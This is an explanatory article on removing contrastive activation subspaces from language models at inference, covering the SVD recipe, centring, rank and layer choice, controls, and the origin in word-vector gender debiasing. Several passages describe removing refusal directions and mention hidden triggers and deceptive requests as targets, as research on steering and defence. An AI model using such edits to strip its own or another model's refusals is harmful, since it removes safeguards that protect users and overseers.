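# Removing contrastive activation subspaces from language models at inference

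## Activations, contrastive pairs and the idea of removing a direction

Removing a contrastive subspace is a way to change a language model's behavior while it runs, without retraining it. Researchers record the model's internal states on pairs of inputs that match in every respect but one, such as a true and a false description of the same photograph. They compute the directions that separate the states within each pair, then subtract those directions from the model's states whenever it answers a request. The idea goes back to work on gender in word vectors. Later researchers applied it to invented objects in image descriptions, toxic text, needless refusals and hidden triggers. The technique belongs to a family of methods called representation engineering. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues,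 2025) surveys more than 130 papers on these methods and describes them as pipelines that first find how the model represents a concept, then use that representation to steer the model on new inputs.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The Llama 3 models from Meta have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Each token enters the model as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, every layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part transforms each token's vector on its own. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, which *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction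 in Large Language Models* (2026) expresses, in slightly different symbols, as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + f(ℓ)

where ℓ counts the layers, a(ℓ) is the attention update and f(ℓ) the feed-forward update. The vector that a model holds for one token at one layer is an *activation*, written h, and d stands for its length.

The smallest of the original Llama 3 models, with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. The largest has 126 layers and activations of 16,384 numbers. A 100-token prompt alone therefore produces 3,200 activations in the smallest model, or about 13 million numbers. Larger models don't always have longer activations. The 20-billion and 120-billion-parameter versions of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, both have activations of 2,880 numbers, according to *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026).

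Models that accept images work in much the same way once the image has been converted to vectors. Ali, Zoabi and colleagues (2026) describe three stages in *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression*. A vision encoder converts the image into visual tokens, a projection layer maps those to vectors of length d, and the language model processes them together with the text.

A language model generates text one token at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the final position has access to the whole input, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026)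 explains.

When generating text, the software usually saves work by keeping intermediate results for earlier tokens (the "keys and values" that attention uses) and computing only the new position. Huang (2026) points out in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* that changing the last activation of the prompt is therefore a different intervention from changing every new token's activation, and that the effect of changing the prompt's last activation persists only if it alters something that later steps use. A *live activation* is one that the model computes while answering a real request, not one that researchers recorded beforehand. Removal acts on live activations, usually at several layers and again for each new token.

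### What it means for a property to lie along a direction

An activation h of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction in that space is a vector v of length one, and the amount of h along v is the inner product of h and v. A property lies along v if this inner product is high when the property is present and low when it is absent. The best-known example comes from word vectors, where the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", as if one direction represented gender across the whole vocabulary.

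The general claim is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a simple form of it, in which an activation is a sum of vectors, one for each concept the model is representing at that point. If that were exactly true, you could delete a concept by finding its vector and subtracting it.

The linear representation hypothesis is not exactly true, so it matters how often it is close enough. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) separate a strong version (every feature a network uses is a direction) from a weak one (some features are). The strong version has counterexamples. For instance, language models appear to arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because any feature that turns out not to be a direction can be counted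 as an exception. Lee and colleagues conclude that a testable claim has to name the model, the layer, the feature and the dataset.

Small changes in the test, the description of a concept or the layer can reverse the answer to whether the concept lies along a direction. GloVe, a set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test and fewer than 30% in a larger one. In another case from the survey, Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use a weighted sum of an activation's numbers, on a small model of the board game Othello. Probes trained to distinguish white from black stones were right 62–75% of the time, while those trained to distinguish "my stone" from "your stone" reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. The board lay along directions only under the second description. Existing theory about why such directions form covers only the last layer,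 but most experiments find the clearest directions in the middle of the network. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

A probe can show that a property is readable from an activation without showing that the model uses it to produce its answer. One way to test whether the model uses it is to intervene on the activation. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues located a direction with a probe, removed it, and measured how much the model's performance changed. This test needs a control, because deleting part of an activation might disturb the output regardless of what that part contained. Huang recommends comparing the result with interventions of the same size in random directions.

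Even a real direction may be hard to isolate. Models seem to store many rarely active features in overlapping parts of the space, which is known as superposition. According to *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), a direction estimated from a limited set of examples can therefore pick up other features that occur alongside the target. Some behaviours may have no good direction. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) tested vectors for 36 datasets of assistant behaviour and personality, and found that they worked more reliably where the differences between paired activations pointed the same way. Braun attributes the less reliable vectors to behaviours that a single line approximates badly.

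Using several directions at once relaxes the assumption somewhat. Seven points on a circle lie in a plane rather than along one direction, so removing the plane's two directions would erase the arrangement. This is one reason to remove a subspace, which is the set of all combinations of a few directions. Removing a subspace does not help with a property that takes a different direction in each context, unless the subspace is very large.

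### Why subtracting a matched pair isolates a property

A *contrastive pair* consists of two inputs that match in everything except the property to be removed. For a photograph of a cup and a plate on a table, one caption might mention the cup and the plate, and the other the cup and a fork that isn't there. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used such pairs in *Nullu*, a method for reducing invented objects in image descriptions. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite accurate descriptions by swapping in objects that an image model would be likely to invent, such as things that often appear with what is in the picture. They then ran both versions, with the same image, through the model being edited, averaged the activations over the tokens at each layer, and subtracted the truthful average from the false one.

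Under the additive picture, the arithmetic is short. Let s stand for everything the two inputs share: the image, most of the wording, the grammar, the style. Let p stand for what the false object contributes. Then

- the false caption gives h⁺ ≈ s + p
- the true caption gives h⁻ ≈ s
- their difference is h⁺ − h⁻ ≈ p

The difference in activations for a single pair still contains a lot of information about the particular object, such as a fork. Over thousands of pairs, the objects vary from forks to dogs to traffic lights, while anything common to invented objects recurs. A matrix factorisation can pick out the directions that recur most.

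Ali and colleagues, who build on the same equation, define p as whatever remains after subtracting the truthful part. They say they do not claim that a transformer splits its activations into independent parts, but they do assume that the remainder is roughly uncorrelated with the truthful part. This assumption matters for removal because, if the two overlap, deleting one also deletes some of the other.

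*Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) shows the cancellation directly. The experiment compares "The hot dog was" with "The cold dog was" in Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, and translates intermediate activations into the vocabulary words they most resemble. Each prompt's activations alone give the same uninformative words, such as "not", "made" and "more". Subtracting the second prompt's activations from the first's gives "fried", "crispy" and "delicious" from the eighth layer on. Subtracting in the other order gives "grooming" and "breeds".

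Small mismatches between paired prompts undermined some of Tuomi's results. Starting one prompt with "the" instead of "The" spoiled the reading at layer 20. The cosine similarity with a cleaner version of the same contrast (1 means an identical direction, 0 an unrelated one) fell from 0.85 to 0.64. A mismatch in the first token is especially damaging because that token's activation is about twenty times as long as the others. In a second experiment, which contrasted reading a novel with watching a lecture, one prompt ended in "boring" and the other in "dull". This mismatch made the early difference vector up to ten times longer and filled the readout with word endings.

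Careless selection across a whole dataset does similar damage. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports a small experiment on ten concepts in which about 90% of the examples came from a single topic. The score of a steering vector built from centred averages fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306, and the vector pointed mostly along the topic (cosine 0.849). Using topic labels to remove that component brought the score to 0.583. The experiment tested adding vectors, but the same problem applies to removing them. If the false captions in a dataset were always longer than the true ones, the difference between them would include length, and the removal would target length too.

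Researchers can also choose which half of an image-caption pair to alter. In *Fighting Hallucinations with Counterfactuals*, Dastmalchi, An and colleagues (2026) kept the true caption and edited the image to contradict it. They argue that this captures errors originating in vision, whereas altered captions mainly capture the language model's habits. Both designs are described as capturing hallucination, but they may not yield the same directions.

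### Four ways of changing behaviour

Apart from rewording the prompt, there are four broad ways to change what a trained model does.

Retraining adjusts the model's parameters, or a small set of added ones, over many gradient steps. Each step computes how the parameters affect an error score and changes them slightly to reduce it. Fine-tuning on examples and training on human preferences are both forms of retraining.

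A *weight edit* also changes parameters permanently, but the methods relevant here compute the change directly. In Nullu, Yang and colleagues multiply a weight matrix in selected layers by a projection, so that its output has no component in the unwanted subspace. Ali and colleagues also write their correction into the weights, but they weaken directions to varying degrees instead of deleting them. The edited model runs as fast as the original.

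*Additive steering* adds a fixed vector to a model's activations during generation, without changing its weights. The vector is often the mean difference, which is the average activation on inputs with a given property minus the average on inputs without it.

*Projection removal* also leaves the weights unchanged. As the model runs, it subtracts the part of each activation that lies in the subspace. Dastmalchi and colleagues do this at every generation step in the upper layers of three image-description models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the operation, for activations of 5,120 numbers, as setting k coordinates to zero and leaving the other 5,120 − k unchanged. These coordinates are measured along rotated axes that line up with the subspace, so they are not the original entries in the list. That paper's experiment applied the same projection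 during training, to see what a model would learn without the subspace.

Suppose three activations have components of 3, 0 and −1 along some direction. Adding −3 to each component gives 0, −3 and −4. The first activation loses the property, but the second, which had none of it, moves just as far. Removing the direction completely sets all three components to 0, so the second activation stays the same and the others change only by the size of their own components. Removal also erases any differences between activations along that direction, including useful ones, and it cannot push a behaviour past zero towards its opposite.

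Removal and weight edits are more closely related. A projection followed by a matrix multiplication is equivalent to a single matrix multiplication, and *Video Unlearning via Low-Rank Refusal Vector* (2025) shows how to absorb an edit of this kind into the next layer's weights. The two methods can still differ, depending on the implementation. A transformer layer adds its output to a running total, so an edit to the feed-forward weights filters only what that layer adds. It leaves in place whatever earlier layers have added to the subspace, while projecting the subspace out of the full activation removes that too. Removal is also easier to undo, because an operator can switch it off, or apply it to only some requests, without keeping a second copy of the model.

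### What the method requires

Descriptions of these methods often call them "training-free", meaning that they do not update the weights or compute gradients. The term is accurate but can mislead, because the methods still require *calibration* before deployment. This involves collecting the pairs, running each one through the model, averaging and subtracting the activations, factorising the resulting matrix, and choosing how many directions to remove, at which layers and how strongly.

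Huang grades methods by the preparation they need and treats calibration as separate from fitting an auxiliary predictor or updating the model. Choosing settings on labelled examples counts as calibration, even if the finished method has no learned parameters. Dastmalchi and colleagues, for example, used a grid search to choose the number of directions, settling on 8, 32 and 64 for three different models. Their calibration involved no training, but it used two other trained models to create the pairs. GPT-3.5 altered 5,000 captions, and an image generator produced five edited pictures for each, 25,000 in all.

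Removal also requires enough access to the model to install an activation hook, which is code that intercepts a layer's output and passes on a modified version. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can install one, as can a company that runs its own closed model, but that company's customers can't if they can only send text and receive text back.

### Safety uses and reliability uses

The applications fall into two groups, which place different demands on the calibration pairs. A *safety use* is meant to reduce harmful output, often where someone is trying to cause it, such as a user coaxing dangerous instructions out of a model or an attacker who has planted a hidden trigger in it. A *reliability use* is meant to reduce errors that arise in ordinary use, such as mentioning a fork that is not on the table or refusing to answer a harmless question.

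When the correction is meant to improve reliability, users aren't trying to make it fail, so a developer can gather pairs that resemble normal traffic and expect them to stay fairly representative. An attacker, however, can keep rewording a request until it produces activations that the pairs didn't cover.

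## How the subspace is computed and subtracted, step by step

Whatever removal takes out of a model comes from the differences between paired activations, so the choice of pairs limits what the method can do. The rest is ordinary linear algebra:

1. Collect N contrastive pairs.
2. Choose the layers to edit, and the token (or average over tokens) whose activation will stand for each input.
3. Run both halves of every pair through the model, subtract one activation from the other, and stack the differences as the rows of the difference matrix D, which has N rows and d columns.
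4. Compute the SVD, D = UΣVᵀ.
5. Keep the first r columns of V as the subspace basis. In the formulas for removal, V means only these columns.
6. While the model runs, replace each activation h at the chosen layers by h − αVVᵀh.

A developer carries out the first five steps once, separately for each layer. The last step runs whenever the model answers a request.

A toy model with activations of three numbers is enough to follow the whole procedure. Suppose the first number carries the property to be removed, the second some detail of wording, and the third the subject of the text. Four pairs give these activations:

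| Pair | With the property | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4.5, 0.5, 2) | (1.5, −0.5, 2) | (3, 1, 0) |
| 2 | (4.5, −0.5, −2) | (1.5, 0.5, −2) | (3, −1, 0) |
| 3 | (4.5, 0.5, 4) | (1.5, −0.5, 4) | (3, 1, 0) |
| 4 | (4.5, −0.5, −4) | (1.5, 0.5, −4) | (3, −1, 0) |

The subject varies more than anything else across the eight activations, but it cancels out of the differences because both halves of a pair share it. The wording still contributes to the differences because the pairs are imperfectly matched, but its contribution changes sign from one pair to the next, while the property always contributes +3.

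### Choosing the layers and the tokens

Every input produces one activation per token at each layer, but D has only one row per pair, so one token's activation must be chosen for each input. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2026) uses the last token. Each of its pairs for studying refusal contains the same request twice, once with an instruction to comply and once with an instruction to follow safety policies strictly. At the last token the model has processed the whole prompt and is about to start its answer, so that is a natural place to look for a decision to refuse.

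An invented object can appear anywhere in an image description, and both methods for that problem average activations over tokens instead. This dilutes the signal, because if a false word changes the activations of one token in twenty, the average retains only a twentieth of the change. Dastmalchi and colleagues also average over the five edited versions of each photograph before subtracting, which cancels some of the quirks of individual edits and leaves one row per photograph.

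Researchers choose which layers to edit by experiment, because no formula gives the right ones. Yang and colleagues tried several ranges on LLaVA-1.5, an image-description model with 32 layers, and measured the percentage of captions that mentioned an object not in the image. The unedited model scored 20.4%. Editing layers 16–32 lowered this to 15.2%, layers 24–32 to 16.2%, layers 28–32 to 18.2%, and the last two layers alone to 16.4%. The unedited score varied by 2.8 points between runs, so these results suggest that editing the widest range works best but establish little else. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, edit a single layer near the middle of the network, which they chose by reading the model's outputs. Editing a badly chosen layer either had no effect or made the model produce nonsense.

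### From differences to directions

The columns v₁, v₂, … of V are perpendicular unit vectors. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … on the diagonal of Σ measure how far the differences extend along each vector, and U records how much each pair contributes. For any unit vector v, ‖Dv‖² is the sum of the squared components of the differences along v. For vᵢ, this sum is σᵢ².

In the toy example the squares add up to 4 × 3² = 36 along the property axis, 4 × 1² = 4 along the wording axis and 0 along the subject axis. The singular values are therefore 6, 2 and 0. The first direction is (1,0,0), and it accounts for 36/40, or 90%, of the total. (With real activations the directions would not line up with the coordinate axes.)

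To see why no other direction does better than v₁, take any v of length one and expand it in terms of the vᵢ:

‖Dv‖² = Σ σᵢ²(v·vᵢ)²

The weights (v·vᵢ)² add up to one, so the right-hand side is a weighted average of the squared singular values. This average cannot exceed σ₁², and it reaches σ₁² when v = v₁. A direction halfway between the property and wording axes captures (36 + 4)/2 = 20 of the 40. By the same argument, v₂ captures the most among directions perpendicular to v₁, and so on for the remaining singular vectors.

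Replacing every row of D with its projection onto the span of the r directions v₁ to vᵣ leaves a squared error of σᵣ₊₁² + σᵣ₊₂² + …, and by the Eckart–Young theorem, no other r-dimensional subspace leaves a smaller error.

This makes the SVD the best summary of D, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the model uses these directions, or that they carry nothing worth keeping. Because removing them may also remove useful information, some methods use generalised eigenvectors to weigh the differences against the model's ordinary variation.

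### How many directions to keep

The ratio σ₁²/Σσᵢ² shows how nearly parallel the differences are. If it is close to 1, a single direction summarises them well and rank-one removal is a reasonable choice. This is true of the toy example, where the ratio is 0.9. Removing the second direction as well would also remove the component for wording, turning an activation of (2,1,5) into (0,0,5).

A common rule is to keep the smallest number of directions whose squared singular values add up to some fraction ρ of the total. In *DecodeShare*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this rule to look for directions that a model relies on across many tasks. They report that the core set of directions they recover is stable for ρ between 0.9 and 0.99. In the toy example, however, a threshold of 0.9 keeps only the property direction, and raising it to 0.95 adds the wording direction.

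A rule that selects directions by their share of the activation differences could discard a small one as noise even if it strongly affects the output. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) took a vector built for additive steering and isolated the part that most directly affected the model's choice between answer letters. That part had only 15.4% of the vector's squared length but accounted for 96.3% of the measured effect.

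Most researchers therefore choose the rank by trial. Yang and colleagues, who say they have no theoretical argument for the best value, tried four ranks on LLaVA-1.5. With rank 2, 20.2% of captions still included an invented object, hardly better than with no edit. The figure was 15.2% with rank 4, 17.8% with rank 8 and 17.2% with rank 16. The rank 4 figure is also their main reported result for that model, and it probably looks somewhat better than it should because it was the best of four. For the same model, Dastmalchi and colleagues settled on 8, the lowest of their three ranks, using pairs made by editing images instead of captions. The right rank seems to depend on the model and the pairs as much as on the property.

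Extra directions also have a cost, which Sharma and colleagues measured in Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight model from Google. They divided requests into five categories, removed the subspace for one category, and recorded the change in the model's preference between refusing and complying (the difference of two log-probabilities):

| Rank | Average change in the targeted category | Average change in the others |
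|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 5.1 |

Adding the third direction did not increase the intended effect, but it made the collateral effect one-third larger. Sharma and colleagues suggest that later directions tend to capture variation shared by several categories. They chose rank 2, though the table covers only one layer of one model.

### Centring and the mean difference

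Principal component analysis (PCA), the usual way to find the main directions in a dataset, subtracts the average row before computing the SVD. When the rows are contrastive differences, this subtraction can remove the direction the method is meant to find.

The average row in the toy example is (3,0,0), which is the mean difference. Subtracting it from each row leaves (0,1,0), (0,−1,0), (0,1,0) and (0,−1,0). The SVD of these centred rows returns (0,1,0), the wording direction. Removing this direction from (2,1,5) gives (2,0,5), which still contains the property but not the wording.

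With m for the mean difference and D꜀ for the centred matrix, the general relation is

DᵀD = D꜀ᵀD꜀ + N mmᵀ

The right singular vectors of D are the eigenvectors of DᵀD, which is the sum of D꜀ᵀD꜀ and N mmᵀ. The first term describes how the differences vary from pair to pair, and the second describes what they have in common. Centring removes the second term. Without centring, v₁ points in nearly the same direction as the mean difference m whenever the common part is much larger than the variation. In the toy example, the directions are exactly the same.

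Even without centring, v₁ can be the wrong direction. If the wording changed by ±4 instead of ±1, the squares would add up to 36 for the property and 64 for the wording, so v₁ would be the wording direction. The mean difference would still be (3,0,0), because the wording cancels in the average. The mean difference is therefore the safer estimate for rank-one removal when some uncontrolled feature is large but changes sign between pairs. Two SVD directions can still capture the property, but subtracting both removes the wording as well.

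A centred SVD can still find the target property if the pairs express it to different degrees. Suppose the differences are (5,1,0), (5,−1,0), (1,1,0) and (1,−1,0). After centring, they vary by ±2 along the property axis and ±1 along the wording axis, so the first component lies along the property axis. Similar variation may explain why Sharma and colleagues get large effects from a centred SVD. They centre so that the components reflect covariance rather than an offset in the mean.

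Published descriptions make it easy to confuse the variants. Yang and colleagues call their step principal component analysis, but their equations factorise the difference matrix as it stands, and Dastmalchi and colleagues list no centring step either. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering image representations, treats the mean difference and the first principal component of a difference matrix as two separate methods. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering language models, offers two forms of PCA with names that point the wrong way:

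- "Center PCA" subtracts each pair's midpoint from both of its activations. This leaves half the difference and its negative, which average to zero, so any further centring has no effect and the result matches the uncentred SVD of D.
- "Diff PCA" takes the differences themselves. A standard PCA routine will then subtract their mean, and with it the mean difference.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) builds a vector for additive steering by centring the differences, combining the leading directions and rescaling the result to the length of the mean difference. Rescaling changes only the vector's length. On the toy data this method gives (0,3,0), up to sign, so adding the vector would move every activation along the wording axis by a distance equal to the property's mean difference.

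The SVD determines v only up to sign, so additive steering needs a way to choose between v and −v. *EasySteer* chooses by checking which set of examples has the higher average component along v. Projection removal doesn't need this check because flipping the sign of a column of V leaves VVᵀ unchanged.

### Full and partial removal

The software computes Vᵀh, a list of r coefficients, multiplies V by this list to get the part of h inside the subspace, and subtracts α times that part from h. For example, if the live activation is h = (2,1,5) and the subspace contains only the property direction, (1,0,0), the coefficient is 2. Full removal (α = 1) then gives (0,1,5), and α = 0.5 gives (1,1,5). An α above 1 reverses the component's sign, so α = 2 gives (−2,1,5).

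Lowering the strength α shrinks the edit without changing its direction, so it does little to protect other behaviours. Sharma and colleagues varied α from 0.1 to 1.0 while removing the subspace for deceptive requests. At lower values, both the intended effect and the largest effect on another category were smaller, but the two stayed comparable in size throughout.

The effect of removal strength also compounds over layers. If neighbouring layers share a direction and add nothing new along it, removing a tenth of the component at each of the 17 layers from 16 to 32 leaves 0.9¹⁷, or about 17% of it. In practice, each layer has its own basis and adds new material, so the figure will differ, but a strength tuned for one layer does not carry over to a range of layers. Calibration also records activations from the unedited model, but during removal every edited layer after the first receives activations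 that earlier edits have already changed.

### Inputs that lack the property

Removal can also change unrelated inputs. It changes h by αVVᵀh, a vector of length α‖Vᵀh‖, which is zero only when h is orthogonal to every direction in V. In the toy model, (0,4,1) has no component along the removed axis, so it stays unchanged. The inputs without the property in the table have a component of 1.5 along that axis, so full removal changes all of them.

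A random rank-2 subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space would contain about 2/4,096, or 0.05%, of an activation's squared length, so if V were unrelated to ordinary activations, removing it would change them very little. The change may be larger because, as Marshall and colleagues note, typical activations often lie far from the origin, and the usual level of most behaviours in a network is not zero. Removing V removes any part of this shared offset that lies inside it, for every input.

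The effect of removal on another feature also depends on that feature. If a later part of the model computes the feature's value as the inner product aᵀh, removal changes that value by at most α‖Vᵀa‖‖Vᵀh‖. *EmoRSS* (2026), which adds a vector instead of projecting, derives a similar bound and concludes that features with little overlap with the edited subspace are almost unaffected. In the toy model, removal leaves the value of the feature (0,1,1) at 6 but lowers that of (1,1,0) from 3 to 1.

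These guarantees hold only at the point of the edit. Removing part of an activation shortens it, and transformers usually rescale an activation before the next component uses it. Going from (2,1,5) to (0,1,5) reduces the length from √30 to √26, so after rescaling, the two untouched numbers are about 7% larger than they would have been without the edit. Later layers are also nonlinear. Huang therefore distinguishes quantities that a researcher can check at the edited layer from ordinary question answering, which has to be measured after the remaining layers have run.

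Marshall and colleagues' remedy is to replace the component with a neutral value instead of zero. Let μ be the average activation on inputs without the property. The edit becomes

h − VVᵀ(h − μ)

The average of the toy activations without the property is μ = (1.5,0,0), so (2,1,5) becomes (1.5,1,5). This is better than the (0,1,5) that plain removal gives, because the activation started at 2 along the property axis, close to the average of 1.5 for inputs without the property and far from the average of 4.5 for inputs with it. Plain removal moves it to 0, outside both groups. Subtracting the whole mean difference, as additive steering might, would move it further, to (−1,1,5).

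The formula expands to h − VVᵀh + VVᵀμ, a projection followed by the addition of a fixed vector, which the software can compute in advance. The corrected version still moves inputs without the property, but for full removal it moves them as little as possible on average, because the mean of a set of points is the single point with the smallest average squared distance to them.

With plain projection, the recurrent model Hermes Eagle RWKV v5 produced strings of digits and word fragments, but it wrote coherent sentences when the neutral average was restored. Marshall and colleagues found that plain projection was an unusually strong intervention in that model, unlike in Llama 2, so restoring the average matters most where it is far from zero. Neither version guarantees that every trace of the property is removed. A closed-form erasure method does guarantee this, but only for traces that a linear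 predictor could use.

### Editing the prompt and editing the answer

Software that caches keys and values processes the whole prompt in a single pass, called prefill, and then generates one token at a time. A developer can remove the subspace during prefill, generation, or both.

Suppose the removal acts at layer 16. If it is active during prefill, the later layers compute the prompt's keys and values from edited activations, and every generated token attends to those. If it starts only with generation, the prompt's cached keys and values still carry the property, and attention in layer 17 can reintroduce it into a token's activations right after layer 16 has removed it. A generation-only edit also doesn't affect the first token of the answer, because the model predicts that token from the last prompt token.

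Subtracting the subspace at prompt tokens can remove information the model needs. For example, the model has to recognise abuse to summarise an abusive message. Dastmalchi and colleagues project at each generation step, while Marshall and colleagues edit all tokens.

The point at which calibration activations are collected also matters. Shao and colleagues removed their shared subspace only during generation, not while the model processed the prompt. On one arithmetic question, removing it at layer 10 turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Removing a subspace estimated from the last prompt token instead, under the same budget, often failed to reproduce the damage.

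This gap comes from where in the text the activations are taken, since the end of a prompt is not like the middle of an answer. Caching alone can't account for it, because a transformer that attends only backwards computes the same activations for the same sequence of tokens, apart from rounding, whether it processes them together or one at a time. Pairs built from complete captions, with activations averaged over the caption tokens, partly avoid the problem because those tokens resemble generated text. The match is still imperfect when the model would not have written those captions itself.

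### The same projection inside the weights

A feed-forward layer ends by multiplying some vector x by a weight matrix W and adding the result to the running total. Because matrix multiplication is associative,

(I − VVᵀ)(Wx) = ((I − VVᵀ)W)x

Projecting the layer's output each time therefore gives the same result as replacing W with (I − VVᵀ)W once. For example, if x = (1,1,1) and W has the rows (1,1,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,5), then Wx = (2,1,5). If the property direction is the first coordinate axis, projecting it out sets the first row of W to zero, and the edited matrix maps the same x to (0,1,5). If the layer also adds a constant vector, that vector needs the same projection.

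The projection has to act on the output. If it is applied to x first, the result is (0,1,1), which W turns into (1,1,5), because the first row of W mixes the second number back into the property. Whether the expression (I − VVᵀ)W filters the output or the input depends on how activations are written. It filters the output when they are columns, as they are here. Yang and colleagues, in their analysis of why the edit works, write activations as rows that multiply W from the left, so there it filters the input.

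The equality covers only what one matrix contributes. To get the same result as projecting the full activation, a developer would have to project the same basis out of every matrix that has added to the activation by that point, starting with the token embeddings. This works because the activation is a sum, and projecting each term gives the same result as projecting the total.

An edit to a weight matrix affects both prompt tokens and generated ones, because the same weights process both. An edit to the activations during inference can be limited to either kind of token, and its strength α can change from one request to the next. A service could apply full strength when a user wants a photograph described and none when the user wants a story based on it, where invented objects are welcome. It could also keep several bases and choose among them. Yang and colleagues tested their method during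 inference by projecting the activations just before an invented word. The word changed from "person" to "mountain", which was correct for that picture, although a single example mainly shows that the basis can be used to edit activations as well as weights.

### Controls for a causal claim

If an error becomes rarer after a subspace is removed, the removed directions may have carried the error, or removing any subspace of that size might have had the same effect. The standard check is to remove random directions instead. Sharma and colleagues replaced each learned subspace with random ones of the same rank, 15 per layer. Averaged over the last 12 layers of three models, removing the learned subspaces shifted the preference for refusing by 3.1 to 5.0, compared with 0.013 to 0.025 for the random ones. The learned effects were 147 to 319 times larger, though the ratio fell to 11 at one layer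 of the Mistral model.

Those controls match the number of dimensions but not the amount removed. A random rank-2 subspace holds very little of an activation, and a learned one may hold far more, so this difference could account for part of the gap. Shao and colleagues also matched the average squared length of the removed part, E‖VVᵀh‖², by adjusting either the removal strength or the number of dimensions. Accuracy stayed near the unedited model's under their controls but dropped steeply when they removed the shared subspace. They also scored fixed answer choices by probability, instead of relying only on generated text, to make sure they were measuring damage to decisions and not just to formatting.

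A second requirement is to test on examples not used in calibration. Sharma and colleagues used 60% of their requests to compute the subspaces, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, and they tested under a neutral instruction that did not appear in the pairs. Shao and colleagues recomputed their subspace with one task left out, then confirmed that removing the subspace still harmed performance on the omitted task. Closely related examples should stay in the same split, so Gao and colleagues kept items that shared a situation and a behaviour together when assigning them to training, validation or testing.

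Recomputing the basis from resampled data shows how much it depends on which pairs were used. Sharma and colleagues did this for subspaces that excluded the directions most tied to the decision to refuse. On a scale where 1 means identical subspaces, the average overlap was 0.69 for Llama-3-8B, 0.40 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.33 for Mistral-7B, against roughly 0.0005 for random subspaces. All three are far above chance, but for Gemma and Mistral, a different sample of pairs would give a noticeably different set of directions to remove.

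Held-out examples in the same format as the calibration pairs can share their flaws. Huang recommends paraphrases to test sensitivity to phrasing, and matched statements with reversed labels to test whether the direction reflects a sentence's form instead of its truth. An additive steering experiment by Gao and colleagues shows why such tests are needed. They built vectors from multiple-choice questions about whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given situation, with the answers labelled A, B and C in that order. The vectors appeared to move four models towards the intended judgement by 4.63 on a log-likelihood scale.

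Gao and colleagues then kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters, so that A meant expected, B taboo and C normal. The models still moved towards the original letter, by 3.00, but their preference for the intended judgement fell by 0.33. On a dataset of everyday moral judgements, however, the vectors followed the meaning more than the letter. Removal can go wrong in the same way. If one half of every pair ends in A and the other half in C, D reflects the letters as well as the property, and the SVD cannot separate them.

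## Removing gender from word vectors, the first use of the recipe

Before transformers, software usually represented word meaning with a word embedding, a table with one fixed vector for each word. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied a table built from Google News articles, with 300 numbers for each of three million words and phrases. The analogy in the title came from this table, as did "father is to doctor as mother is to nurse".

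Their method has most of the steps of activation removal, but it works on word vectors rather than a running model's activations. They took ten word pairs, such as she/he, woman/man and Mary/John, and subtracted each pair's midpoint from both of its word vectors. They then computed an SVD of the results, which is equivalent to computing one on the uncentred differences between the paired vectors. The top direction explained most of the variation among the ten pairs, far more than the top direction of ten random vectors would, so they took it as the gender direction.

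They removed this direction only from words they considered neutral. They used dictionary definitions to pick 218 words that ought to keep their gender, such as "sister", then used a linear classifier to extend the list to 6,449. For every other word, they subtracted the component along the gender direction and rescaled the vector to length one. They also adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word was equally close to both. This adjustment can lose real differences in meaning, since "to grandfather a regulation" has a meaning that "grandmother" lacks. Removing gender from a language model's activations can't rely on a list like this, because the same kind of activation may carry gender legitimately in one sentence and as a stereotype in the next.

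To test the result, Bolukbasi and colleagues generated 150 analogies from "she" and "he" and showed each to ten crowd workers. A majority judged 19% of the analogies stereotyped before the edit and 6% after it. The completion of "he is to doctor as she is to" changed from "nurse" to "physician", while appropriate analogies, such as "she is to ovarian cancer as he is to prostate cancer", remained. Scores on three standard tests of embedding quality changed by at most 0.4 points (from 62.3, 54.5 and 57.0 to 62.4, 54.1 and 57.0).

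The collateral effect is small because occupation words align only weakly with the gender direction. Across 327 occupations, the average absolute cosine with it was 0.08. A word at that level has only 0.64% of its squared length along the direction, so removing that component hardly changes how close the word is to other neutral words. This helps preserve benchmark scores, but it also leaves stereotyped words near each other. Bolukbasi and colleagues called this "indirect bias", and gave the example of "receptionist" being closer to "softball" than to "football". The edit reduced the bias in that example, but they had no ground truth for measuring indirect bias in general.

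### Recovering gender after the removal

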